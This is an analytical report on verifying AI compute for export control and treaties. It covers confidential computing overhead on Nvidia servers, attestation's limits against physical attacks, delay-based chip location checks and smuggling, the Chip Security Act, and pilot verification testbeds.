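Nvidia measured how much confidential computing slows a Blackwell server, an HGX B300, running a 397-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 3.5. It compared tokens produced per second with confidential computing on and off, in 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Output fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, and by 3.9% on average. Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, which is close to the best of these results.

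Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting instructions to the GPU, which has a larger effect when the CPU sends many small pieces of work. Encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU are also slower. Attestation itself adds little delay because it typically happens once, at start-up.

These are the vendor's own results, and they cover only inference. Training sends larger pieces of work to each GPU, which might reduce the slowdown, but it also moves far more data between machines, which might increase it. If training also ran 3.9% slower, the 96-day run would take about four days longer. Petrie and Aarne guessed that developers would accept an overhead of 5% to satisfy a regulation, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Measuring the slowdown on a large training cluster would settle this.

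### When the owner is the party being checked

Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the product should withstand software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as using a device to read data passing between the CPU and the GPU. They place "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, which Ansari finds is the usual limit for confidential computing products. Academic teams with physical access to servers have undermined the servers' attestation. Under the vendors' own terms, such results do not break any promise to customers.

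This is usually a reasonable risk for a cloud customer. The cloud company owns the machine and could attack it, but its business depends on customers' trust. It guards its buildings, vets its technicians and could face lawsuits if one of them stole a customer's data. The customer mostly needs protection from a dishonest employee or another customer, who would have limited time with the hardware.

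In the cloud, customer and provider have opposing interests, so at least one of them wants the attestation to be honest. Under a treaty, the AI developer and the data-centre owner may both answer to the same government, and in a secret state project there may be nobody inside the building who wants honest attestation. The guards and technicians work for the side that may want to cheat, and a state can attack its own servers for years without fearing a lawsuit.

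On 21 October 2026 Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models run them on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres, as the Chinese outlet 界面新闻 (Jiemian News) reported in *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer operates and verifies the environment, and the data centre's owner stays outside the protected area. This could bring confidential computing to much larger clusters for purely commercial reasons, which would reduce the work needed to implement a treaty. But it gives control to the AI developer, whose training runs the treaty would restrict.

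Ruiloba Portilla points out that remote attestation requires the chip to keep a private key secret, unlike secure start-up, which needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite. Anyone who obtained the private key could forge reports. Each GPU has its own private key, so a verifier can limit the damage by keeping a register that ties every key to one chip in one known place. Without a register, a valid signature shows only that the report came from someone holding a genuine Nvidia key.

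### From commercial to governance-grade attestation

Ansari calls attestation "governance-grade" if it could resist a state with physical access to the chips, and judges the gap between this and commercial attestation to be substantial but narrowing. Some of the remaining work is in software. Developers have to write the logging program described above, make it handle disguised workloads, and get it to produce one consistent account across thousands of servers.

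Both sides also have to agree that the program does only what it should. Ruiloba Portilla describes several ways to do this. An independent auditor can read the code and sign its hash, which inspires trust but is slow. Reviewers inside the AI company can sign it instead, which keeps the code private but requires the verifier to trust the company. Trusted software, perhaps an AI system, can also review the code inside a protected area and attest to the result. This would be quicker, but both sides would have to agree on the reviewing software.

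The hardware needs more time. Baker and colleagues want openly published and thoroughly vetted designs for secure start-up, confidential computing and protection against tampering. The leading chip companies would then have to adopt them, and inspectors would need a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design. Ansari notes that cryptographic methods are often built into a chip's circuits, so if one became unsafe, the owner might have to replace the chip. That is a bigger problem for a treaty, which could last for decades, than for a cloud company, which replaces its GPUs every few years anyway.

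Some of this may be unnecessary if the agreement includes inspections, because the hardware would then only have to be tamper-evident, the standard that Ansari recommends. Inspectors could cut open a random sample of chips to examine their circuits. This destroys the chips but is affordable. The first section's sample of 29 chips, which gives a 95% chance of finding tampering that affects a tenth of the cluster, would cost $870,000 at $30,000 per chip, or about 0.1% of the price of 30,000 H100s.

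This argument is persuasive for a large violation that has to continue for months. But it requires attacks to leave traces, and some physical attacks may leave the chip unmarked. Inspectors would then have to rely on evidence from the whole server, such as seals, camera recordings and a log of everyone who opened it. Manufacturers design GPU servers for easy repair, so honest technicians would break seals regularly. A red team would have to find out which attacks inspectors can recognise afterwards, and on current chips they may recognise too few.

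A state could also use commercial attestation on a much smaller scale. Ruiloba Portilla describes an alternative in which only the separate cluster that recomputes a random sample of the records uses confidential computing. This is much cheaper than protecting every server, and it reduces the problem of physical access because guards from both sides can watch one small cluster far more closely than a building with 30,000 GPUs. Guards cannot detect a flaw planted in the chips before delivery, so the two sides might still want to repeat each check on computers from different suppliers, as Cankaya proposes.

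## Location checks on exported chips

The signing key that lets an Nvidia chip prove its identity can also help show where the chip is. If a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and the signed reply comes back fast enough, the chip must be nearby. This check is the closest of all the hardware checks on AI chips to becoming a legal requirement. The United States bars sales of its best AI chips to China, but smugglers take them there anyway. On 8 December 2026, congressional negotiators released a defence bill that would make companies track the chips they export.

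An export-control office mainly wants to know which customers to investigate, and it can refuse further sales to anyone who doesn't cooperate. A location check can be useful for export control even if it is too weak for a treaty.

### How many chips reach China

There is strong evidence that chips are smuggled, but no reliable count of how many. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats the diversion of AI chips to China as indisputable and its exact volume as unknown. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal reported in *US Congress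 Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told the publication Transformer how chips are usually smuggled into China. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000.

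The known cases vary just as widely in size. A *Financial Times* investigation found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a *New York Times* report that a Shenzhen vendor arranged a shipment worth over $100 million, and a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The largest figure is for Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of funnelling at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*).

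At $30,000 to $37,500 per chip (the higher figure is the average in the Russian case), $7.5 billion would buy 200,000 to 250,000 chips. The true number could be much lower, because the sum may include whole servers, newer chips or a smuggler's mark-up. Even the $1 billion case could involve around 30,000 chips, enough for the first section's example training run. But smuggled chips probably end up with many buyers, and a large training run needs its chips in one network.

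Adding these cases together would not give a reliable total, because different investigators may have counted the same companies or shipments. For example, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, traced the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under US scrutiny. Some of the figures are allegations, and a vendor's offer may never lead to a delivery. The cases also include only smuggling that somebody noticed, so the true total could be much higher.

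Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reports that US authorities have hidden trackers in selected shipments. The trackers help them build a case against smugglers they already suspect, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, can't use them to find out where all the other chips went after their first sale.

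### How a delay gives a distance

The usual proposal relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A landmark server sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and stops the clock. If the exchange took t milliseconds and the signal travels v kilometres per millisecond, the chip's distance d is at most

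d = v × t ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 ms means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a landmark server in Singapore times their replies. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from the server, so a signal through fibre would need at least 26 ms for the round trip. If a chip replies within 2 ms, it is within 200 km of Singapore and can't be in China.

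A slow reply shows much less, because congestion, indirect cable routes and the time the chip takes to sign all add to the delay, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the estimate. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away. A regulator has to check whether each chip is where it is supposed to be, and treat the lack of a fast reply as a reason to ask questions. Using several landmarks narrows the possible location, because each reply places the chip within a circle around that landmark, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

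The speed of 200 km per millisecond also assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a chip with a 10 ms round trip could be up to 1,500 km away, rather than 1,000 km. An export-control office may reasonably assume fibre, based on what it knows about how its customers' data centres connect to the internet. A treaty verifier would be safer using the 1,500 km limit, and would need closer landmarks to locate chips as precisely.

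Transformer notes that GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, favours delay-based checks because they are harder to falsify, although less precise.

The loss of precision depends on the network. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in fibre takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 32 km and back. A circle with that radius covers some 3,200 square kilometres, more than four times the area of Singapore. This accuracy is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish between data centres in the same city.

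### What the check assumes about the key

These calculations locate whatever signed the reply, so they locate the chip only if its private key has never left it. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract the key, which would make the location check fail.

One proposal is to identify each GPU by a fingerprint of the hardware itself instead of a stored key. A proof of concept re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Tests on a few chips in a laboratory can't show whether fingerprints stay distinct among millions of chips or stable as the chips age, so for now location checks depend on a stored key.

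This may not matter much for export control, because a smuggler who has to attack thousands of chips one at a time faces higher costs and a greater risk of discovery, and some will give up. A state could overcome these obstacles more easily. The same is true of attestation, which depends on the same kind of key.

### Prototypes and costs

Researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100, using servers rented from Google's cloud as landmarks. Transformer reports that renting servers could save the expense of building a separate network. The demonstration shows that a chip already on the market can respond to these checks without new circuitry. It is weaker evidence that a global system would work, because that system would have to cope with faults, busy networks and uncooperative owners.

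Brass and Aarne estimated in the IAPS report that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer links a figure of under $1 million to the firmware update alone, and gives a separate IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year:

100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a year

500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year

The estimates probably assume systems of different sizes. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 420 H100s, so the servers are cheap compared with the chips they would check. Neither estimate includes much information about the cost of inspectors or the staff who would follow up every missing reply.

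Estimates of the time needed also differ. IAPS has suggested that a rollout could take as little as six months, while critics of a quick deadline point out that major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. The longer estimate applies only if the check needs new hardware. James Petrie, whose licensing designs are described earlier, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the processors already contain the necessary key.

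### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They looked at delay-based checks (which they call ping-based location verification), other kinds of geolocation, inventory software, and inspections done in person, by video or by mailing chips in. Ping-based checks and physical inspections came out best. The two complement each other because pings are cheaper and easier to extend as the number of chips grows, while inspectors can find out why a chip didn't respond.

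The CSET study recommends making one central body responsible for knowing where every chip should be and checking that it is there. A chip may change hands several times, and if each owner had to report its own losses, a dishonest owner could say nothing. A third party certified by BIS would run the landmark servers, because a chipmaker in that role would have a conflict of interest in having to report its own customers.

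CSET wants a test period before the government decides whether to require this system. Companies would first use whichever method they preferred, and BIS could later require the methods that worked or keep the choice open. The test would produce operating data that no one has yet, including how often chips that haven't been diverted fail to respond.

CSET judges the cost of location checks "feasible but non-trivial" and expects them to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. It also finds significant shortcomings that limit the net benefit, and thinks they have received too little attention in the debate. One limit is that the checks are accurate to 20 miles at best. Another is that a missing reply is only a reason to investigate.

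If repairs, network faults and shutdowns kept 1% of the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips from responding to location checks in a given month, 200,000 chips would be unaccounted for, far more than a large training run needs. An export-control office could start with recently founded companies in countries known for smuggling and ignore most of the rest. A treaty verifier could not safely ignore any large group of missing chips, so it would need either a much lower failure rate or many more inspectors.

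### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

A commercial system is already in use on a modest scale. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The monitoring data could also indicate which country the chips were in. The software was optional for customers at first.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require its Fleet Intelligence software at "neoclouds" outside the United States (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had earlier described a similar condition for cloud providers in that region that wanted official partner status.

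The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This trial is far larger than the H100 demonstration but covers only about 0.5% of the world's frontier chips. Most participants so far are customers with no reason to hide anything. A shell company that buys chips and vanishes may never install the software, though Nvidia can pressure regular customers by refusing to supply them.

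Nvidia has said little in public about whether it could do more. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives were more forthcoming in private. He said the company never put anything in writing but reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) dates the interview's publication to 12 November 2026.

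In March 2026, by contrast, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Foster's account of the private conversations is thin evidence by itself, since he sponsors the legislation and is the only source for them, but it fits with other evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Independent experts also agreed with Foster that much of the technology is already in Nvidia's chips, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

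Both positions could be right, since Nvidia can probably make a cooperative customer's chip answer a ping, and the association can fairly say that nobody has tested a mandatory system worldwide. The trade groups want global validation before any mandate. The Action Fund replies that this is circular, because only deployment could provide that validation. CSET's test period is a sensible way to resolve the disagreement.

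### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight House members introduced a version on 15 May. The bill originally required location checks to be in place within 180 days of becoming law. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location features on advanced chips.

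The requirement then became looser. A draft that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August allowed one year, but still required a mechanism that "permits location verification". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed a version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* that would accept any mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has diverted a chip. Regular audits, statements from a trusted company that keeps secure control of the chips, and pings through a landmark server would all qualify.

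The June text gives the Commerce Department these deadlines:

| Time after the act becomes law | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Draft rules |
| One year | Final rules, and a mechanism for every covered chip that leaves the country |
| Two years | First assessment of stronger mechanisms |
| Up to two years after that assessment | Power to require the stronger mechanisms |

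The act's June text is less ambitious than some of the designs described earlier. It doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, or a feature that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, and the department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

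Other provisions would help a future verifier. The department could record every covered chip's location and current user, which would partly supply the chip register that off-chip verification needs. Its later assessments would have to estimate the cost of defeating each mechanism at scale. That estimate would show how far the checks are from withstanding a state, which the prototypes do not show.

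In July 2025 industry groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a mandatory location feature could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. This is a reasonable worry about any function that must respond to outside messages. The June text is meant to address it by excluding mechanisms that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security and by allowing audits, which need no new software.

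In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that the act is too weak and too slow. The act refers to "periodic" audits, which an owner may be able to predict. Inspectors learn more from visits that are random or at very short notice.

Some supporters of the act may have a commercial interest in it. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology endorsed it, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, and they might hope to sell the services it requires. GeoComply, a location-checking company, and ASF co-wrote *The Chip Security Act* (2026), which urges Congress to pass the act.

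By July 2026 the Senate was preparing to add the act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other chip bills. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The text includes new chip-tracking requirements for businesses, and the House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one is likely to pass, though the details may differ from the June version.

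If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the one-year deadline intact, the requirement will apply by the end of 2027, about 31 months after Cotton introduced the bill. The process takes that long even though the check needs no new hardware, no foreign government's agreement and no access to anyone's models. Most of the time goes to legislation, consultation and rule-making, and little to engineering.

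Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he plans a stricter bill in the new year, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate. Reuters described the same idea in 2025, when he was preparing to propose that unlicensed chips should not start up. This requirement would turn a location check into the kind of enforcement that foreign buyers fear most.

### China's complaint about the H20

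China has already objected to much less. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia responded that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and that it opposes both. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to put the chip measures in the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

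Delay-based checks need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, as Transformer points out. But for the reasons given earlier, a buyer can't easily confirm that a rival's chip contains only the location check. A military that keeps a data centre's location secret also won't want its chips answering an American server, even if the reply contains only a nonce and a signature. The Action Fund suggests on-site audits for machines kept offline, but a rival's military would then have to admit foreign inspectors.

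The complaint may have been partly tactical, since China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, but it shows that consent is a separate problem from engineering. The United States can impose a location check as a condition of sale, and a buyer who dislikes it can only go elsewhere. Under a treaty, the state that owns the chips has to agree to the check and keep cooperating with it. China would reject a landmark network run by a BIS-certified contractor for the same reason the United States would reject a Chinese one. Each side would need its own landmarks or a neutral operator, and some assurance about keys that an American company installed.

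Tracking could also reduce the number of chips that can be tracked, because some foreign buyers will switch to suppliers such as Huawei if they come to see American chips as surveillance devices. Huawei's chips remain well behind Nvidia's, which limits this risk for now, but China is trying to expand production quickly.

One way to win consent is to offer something in return. The first report to Congress under the June text would have to include any recommendations for exporting chips more freely if they carry security mechanisms. Similarly, the Action Fund argues that officials could approve more sales if they could check where the chips went. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which is no longer in effect, set a precedent. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an authorisation under that rule for data-centre operators, which depended on their ability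 to verify that chips had not left the intended country. Delay-based checks were one possible method.

Such a bargain could suit countries like Malaysia, which want American chips and have less reason than China to fear an American landmark server. It offers China very little at present, because the same defence bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, with or without location checks.

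### A known place and an unknown workload

Location checks also miss remote use, because the chips stay where they are allowed to be. Chinese companies can rent American chips in other countries, and some rent them inside the United States. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres on American soil. Most of that share is thought to come from ByteDance, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, with a plausible range from 10,000 to 200,000.

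Huang told senators that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. The Commerce Department has responded with a rule on remote access through foreign data centres, but it doesn't cover American ones. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* rejects location tracking altogether as a poor match for how companies build, deploy and move chips. That seems too dismissive, since location checks could expose the shell companies behind ordinary smuggling, even though regulators can't use them to find out whose work a chip is doing.

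A treaty on training compute would mainly use location checks to test whether a chip register is accurate. If 30,000 registered chips keep responding from the right area, the owner probably hasn't sent them abroad or to a distant secret site. The checks could still miss an undeclared cluster within 20 miles of the declared building, as well as chips that were never registered. The American act would leave out chips in the United States, and Chinese-made chips would need their own system, so both countries' largest domestic clusters would be the hardest to cover.

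Even a perfect register would show only how many chips were in each place, so the verifier would need other checks to learn what the chips were computing.

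## Pilots on working GPU servers

Researchers have tested most workload checks one at a time, on machines they controlled. A pilot combines several checks on servers that do real work, where technicians replace parts, jobs change without notice, and faulty monitoring equipment can interrupt a user. Two companies had started such projects by late 2026. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is building a test site in Europe, and Amodo, the engineering firm behind the memory-wiping experiments, is building a system for recomputation. Neither appears to have published results by early December.

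### Lucid Computing's European testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at an unnamed, government-funded research institute. The institute runs clusters for domestic users and has agreed to let the company put verification equipment in the path of live workloads. The first set-up covers two servers with eight H100s each, and tests three claims that a data-centre operator might make:

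| Claim | Evidence | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Where the compute runs | An identity fixed in each server's hardware, for auditors to compare with its physical location | Detect an unauthorised move |
| How the operator uses it | A signed description of each job, compared with power and network readings | Infer computation from power with at most 10% error; detect traffic above an agreed limit |
| Which model the servers have loaded | Attestation by the CPUs and GPUs | None listed separately |

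Each server gets a control module built around an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The module starts before the rest of the server, checks the other components' firmware, holds the server's identity and signs its power readings. A programmable network card and a traffic shaper restrict what the server can send and receive, and record measurements of the traffic but not its contents.

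Suppose an operator signs a job manifest declaring that a server will spend the day answering questions with one particular model. A separate computer inside the cluster, which Lucid calls the Assurance Node, compares the manifest with the attested model, the power readings and the network measurements, then issues a signed receipt. Each receipt depends on a hash of the one before, so altering or removing one later would break the chain. The model, the customers' data and the full traffic are meant to stay private.

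This helps secrecy but limits what the records can prove. Cankaya argues that a treaty needs evidence that identifies every pass through a model, because total FLOP or the split between training and inference reveals too little about hidden work. Lucid's network measurements could show that a server sent far more data than its declared job required, but not the questions and answers in that data, which a verifier needs for recomputation. Lucid plans to develop recomputation separately and test it in its partners' research clusters.

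The most useful part of the project is probably its red-teaming arrangement. In the laboratory tests of workload classifiers, the researchers mostly devised their own ways to disguise workloads. Here, Lucid builds and repairs the system, while the institute directs an independent red team and writes the test plan without showing it to the company first. The attacks cover firmware and hardware, false attestation and power readings, hidden communication, information leaks and physical tampering. Before testing begins, the two sides agree on publication rules that require them to publish failures as well as successes.

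Lucid has also committed to fixing every serious vulnerability that the testing uncovers. That commitment would require little if the red team were weak and found few vulnerabilities. Even a strong team will have less time to search for them than a state would.

The announcement presents the project as just beginning and asks outsiders which claims it should test. Amodo, writing after July 2026, described the testbed as already operating. Both could be true if the company has installed some equipment but has not started the attacks. If the 18 months began in the second half of 2026, the project will end in the first half of 2028. By then Lucid expects to have a working 16-GPU demonstrator, an open-source reference design, and published formats for the manifests and receipts. Other teams could use the formats and the record of attacks even if this equipment fails.

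### What a 10% error could hide

Lucid's target for power readings is an error of at most 10% against H100 benchmarks, where the true amount of computing is known. On a training run of 10^26 FLOP, that margin is

0.10 × 10^26 = 10^25 FLOP

An estimate that met the target could therefore miss enough computing to reach the EU AI Act's threshold for models that pose systemic risk.

How serious this is depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors make some chips' estimates too high and others too low, so they largely cancel out in the total. If each chip's estimate is typically off by 10% and the errors are independent, the error in the total for N chips is about 10% ÷ √N, or 2.5% for 16 chips and 0.06% for 30,000. On the 10^26 FLOP run, the total would be off by about 6×10^22 FLOP, which is too little to matter.

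Systematic errors push every estimate in the same direction. If the method underestimates every chip by 10%, the total is also 10% too low, and adding chips or taking more readings doesn't recover the missing 10^25 FLOP.

Estimates of computation from power use are prone to systematic error because the energy per operation depends on the kind of work. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that 100,000 H100s and their servers need about 150 megawatts. It reported that AI companies reached 35% of peak speed with 8-bit numbers and 40% with 16-bit numbers, but the 8-bit peak is twice as high. In 100 days, the cluster could do about 6×10^26 FLOP in 8-bit format or 3.4×10^26 in 16-bit. If the two formats draw similar power, a verifier who wrongly assumes 16-bit work will underestimate every chip's computation by 43%.

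The testbed can measure part of this, because engineers can run known work on its 16 chips and separate the variation between chips from the error they share. But the shared error will change with the number format, the model and the software, so a result of 8% on one benchmark is weak evidence of the error on other workloads. The most useful result would be the largest error across many kinds of work, including jobs that the red team designed to make the meter give false readings.

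Auditing a company's records might give a smaller error. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log the GPU-hours of every workload, publish how they divide their computing among research, customers and other uses, and have a third party check the figures. They think their basic method would be too weak to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even when companies have strong reasons to cheat.

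This design is untested, and its 6% applies to a company's entire computing capacity. For a company with a million H100s, that would be 60,000 chips, which could do about 2×10^26 FLOP in 96 days. The percentage is lower than Lucid's, but the company could hide more computation than the whole training run in the earlier example used.

### Recomputation on a rack of H200s

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI research. Amodo presents its pilot as part of that work. The company is combining network taps with DiFR, which compares a recorded answer with a recomputed one, on a rack of Nvidia H200s.

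Lucid's network card measures the volume of traffic, while taps combined with recomputation can test its contents. Amodo's system is therefore better suited to showing that a server ran a particular approved model.

Amodo's description of the pilot is much shorter than Lucid's and gives no host, red team, accuracy target, completion date or results. It lists three examples of claims that verification might support: that a cluster did only inference, that it served a model which had passed certain tests, and that a training run used agreed code and data. DiFR has so far worked only on inference, so the pilot can best support the claim about which model was served and would give little direct evidence about training.

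A small pilot can still reveal a lot about the equipment, because a tap that can't keep up with one busy cable will also fail in a data centre with thousands of them. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports on a meeting of about 40 people in Berkeley who were planning verification systems. According to the report, small demonstrations made from off-the-shelf parts can come close to representing the equipment that a treaty would need. Engineers could build a tap from a programmable network card, which is easier to experiment with, or from an FPGA, which has better security properties.

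Other teams are working on parts of such a system. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a May 2026 meeting where Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a recomputation prototype that handles the small differences between repeated runs. RAND was also hiring engineers to build prototypes. Anthropic has committed to prototyping "provable inference", which would tie a model's answers to a specific set of weights. AI companies have a commercial reason to want this, because it could reveal insider tampering with a model. Checks on which model is running may therefore improve faster than checks on training, which fewer customers need.

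Researchers without a data centre can also apply to use a second Lucid site, in Sunnyvale, California. Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* offers them free access to a production facility if they agree to publish their findings. The site had one cabinet, no guarantee of GPUs and none of the fast networking that training requires. Researchers can use it to study how monitoring equipment fits around cables, access rules and maintenance, but the company warns that it is unsuitable for measuring how a large cluster behaves.

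### Export-controlled chips and licensed clusters

The chips in both pilots, H100s and H200s, are export-controlled because the United States restricts their sale to China. Using them does not by itself make a site a licensed overseas cluster, which is a data centre abroad that received its chips under a US export licence and whose operator must meet the licence's conditions. Neither company describes its pilot as a condition of a licence, and the European institute takes part by agreement.

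The difference matters because a licence lets the United States insist on checks. Some of the conditions are public. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the rules that BIS, the export-control office, set in January 2026, when it began to consider H200 sales to China case by case. Applicants had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders, and total shipments to China could not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users. The chips had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where they would incur a 25% tariff.

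The security conditions required licensees to identify their customers and downstream users, restrict resale, disclose prospective remote users and block unauthorised remote access. None of the conditions Tang and Tran list requires a meter, a network tap or recomputation. Tang and Tran expect even these rules to be hard to audit and enforce once the chips are in China.

Those audits could matter a great deal. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would allow China to buy just under a million H200s. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so a million of them in one cluster could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about three days. In practice the chips would go to many buyers, but a verifier who knew only their names couldn't tell what they were training.

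Stricter conditions may be easier to impose in other countries. A working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, where Tang and Tran work, thought it "quite doable" in principle to make exports for overseas data centres conditional on requirements such as screened users, approved locations and auditable compliance. Cloud companies already meter customers' usage for billing, which would give auditors a starting point. The group was more cautious about monitoring workloads, partly because of privacy.

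Members of the group also pointed out that a developer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, so regulators might have to set the threshold for each cluster ten times lower. To enforce a rule aimed at runs of 10^26 FLOP, they would then have to detect 10^25 FLOP at each site. If a site also did 10^26 FLOP of declared work, a 10% systematic error in its power meter could hide the site's share of the forbidden run.

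The large data centres planned in the Gulf are an obvious place to try more ambitious checks, because installers could fit taps and sensors during construction and the buyers want American chips badly enough to accept conditions. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) describes the present as a "regulatory interregnum", with a successor to the earlier export rules still taking shape, and recommends designing verification into new projects. The US government doesn't normally publish individual export licences, so a workload check at a Gulf site could exist without the public knowing.

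The largest known check on chips abroad is still Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, but the reports it collects for export control concern location.

### From 16 GPUs to 100,000

Lucid says its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has solved scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators, and the company considers the hardest parts to be the number of devices and the assurance that they are installed correctly. It expects to limit and measure information leaks but not eliminate them. Its equipment can't detect work on undeclared computers.

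Sixteen H100s would need almost 500 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Training continuously for the whole 18 months, they would do about 3×10^23 FLOP, or 0.3% of such a run. The two servers have about 1.3 terabytes of GPU memory, at 80 gigabytes per chip, but the weights of the largest models take up several terabytes, so the testbed can check which model is loaded only for smaller models.

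A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 eight-GPU servers. With one control module and one network card per server, the design would need 25,000 devices. Training clusters commonly give every GPU its own network card, which would raise the total to 112,500. If installing and inspecting the equipment took two hours per server, 50 people would need about three months. A treaty would probably require inspectors from both sides to watch the installation and to return whenever technicians replaced a server.

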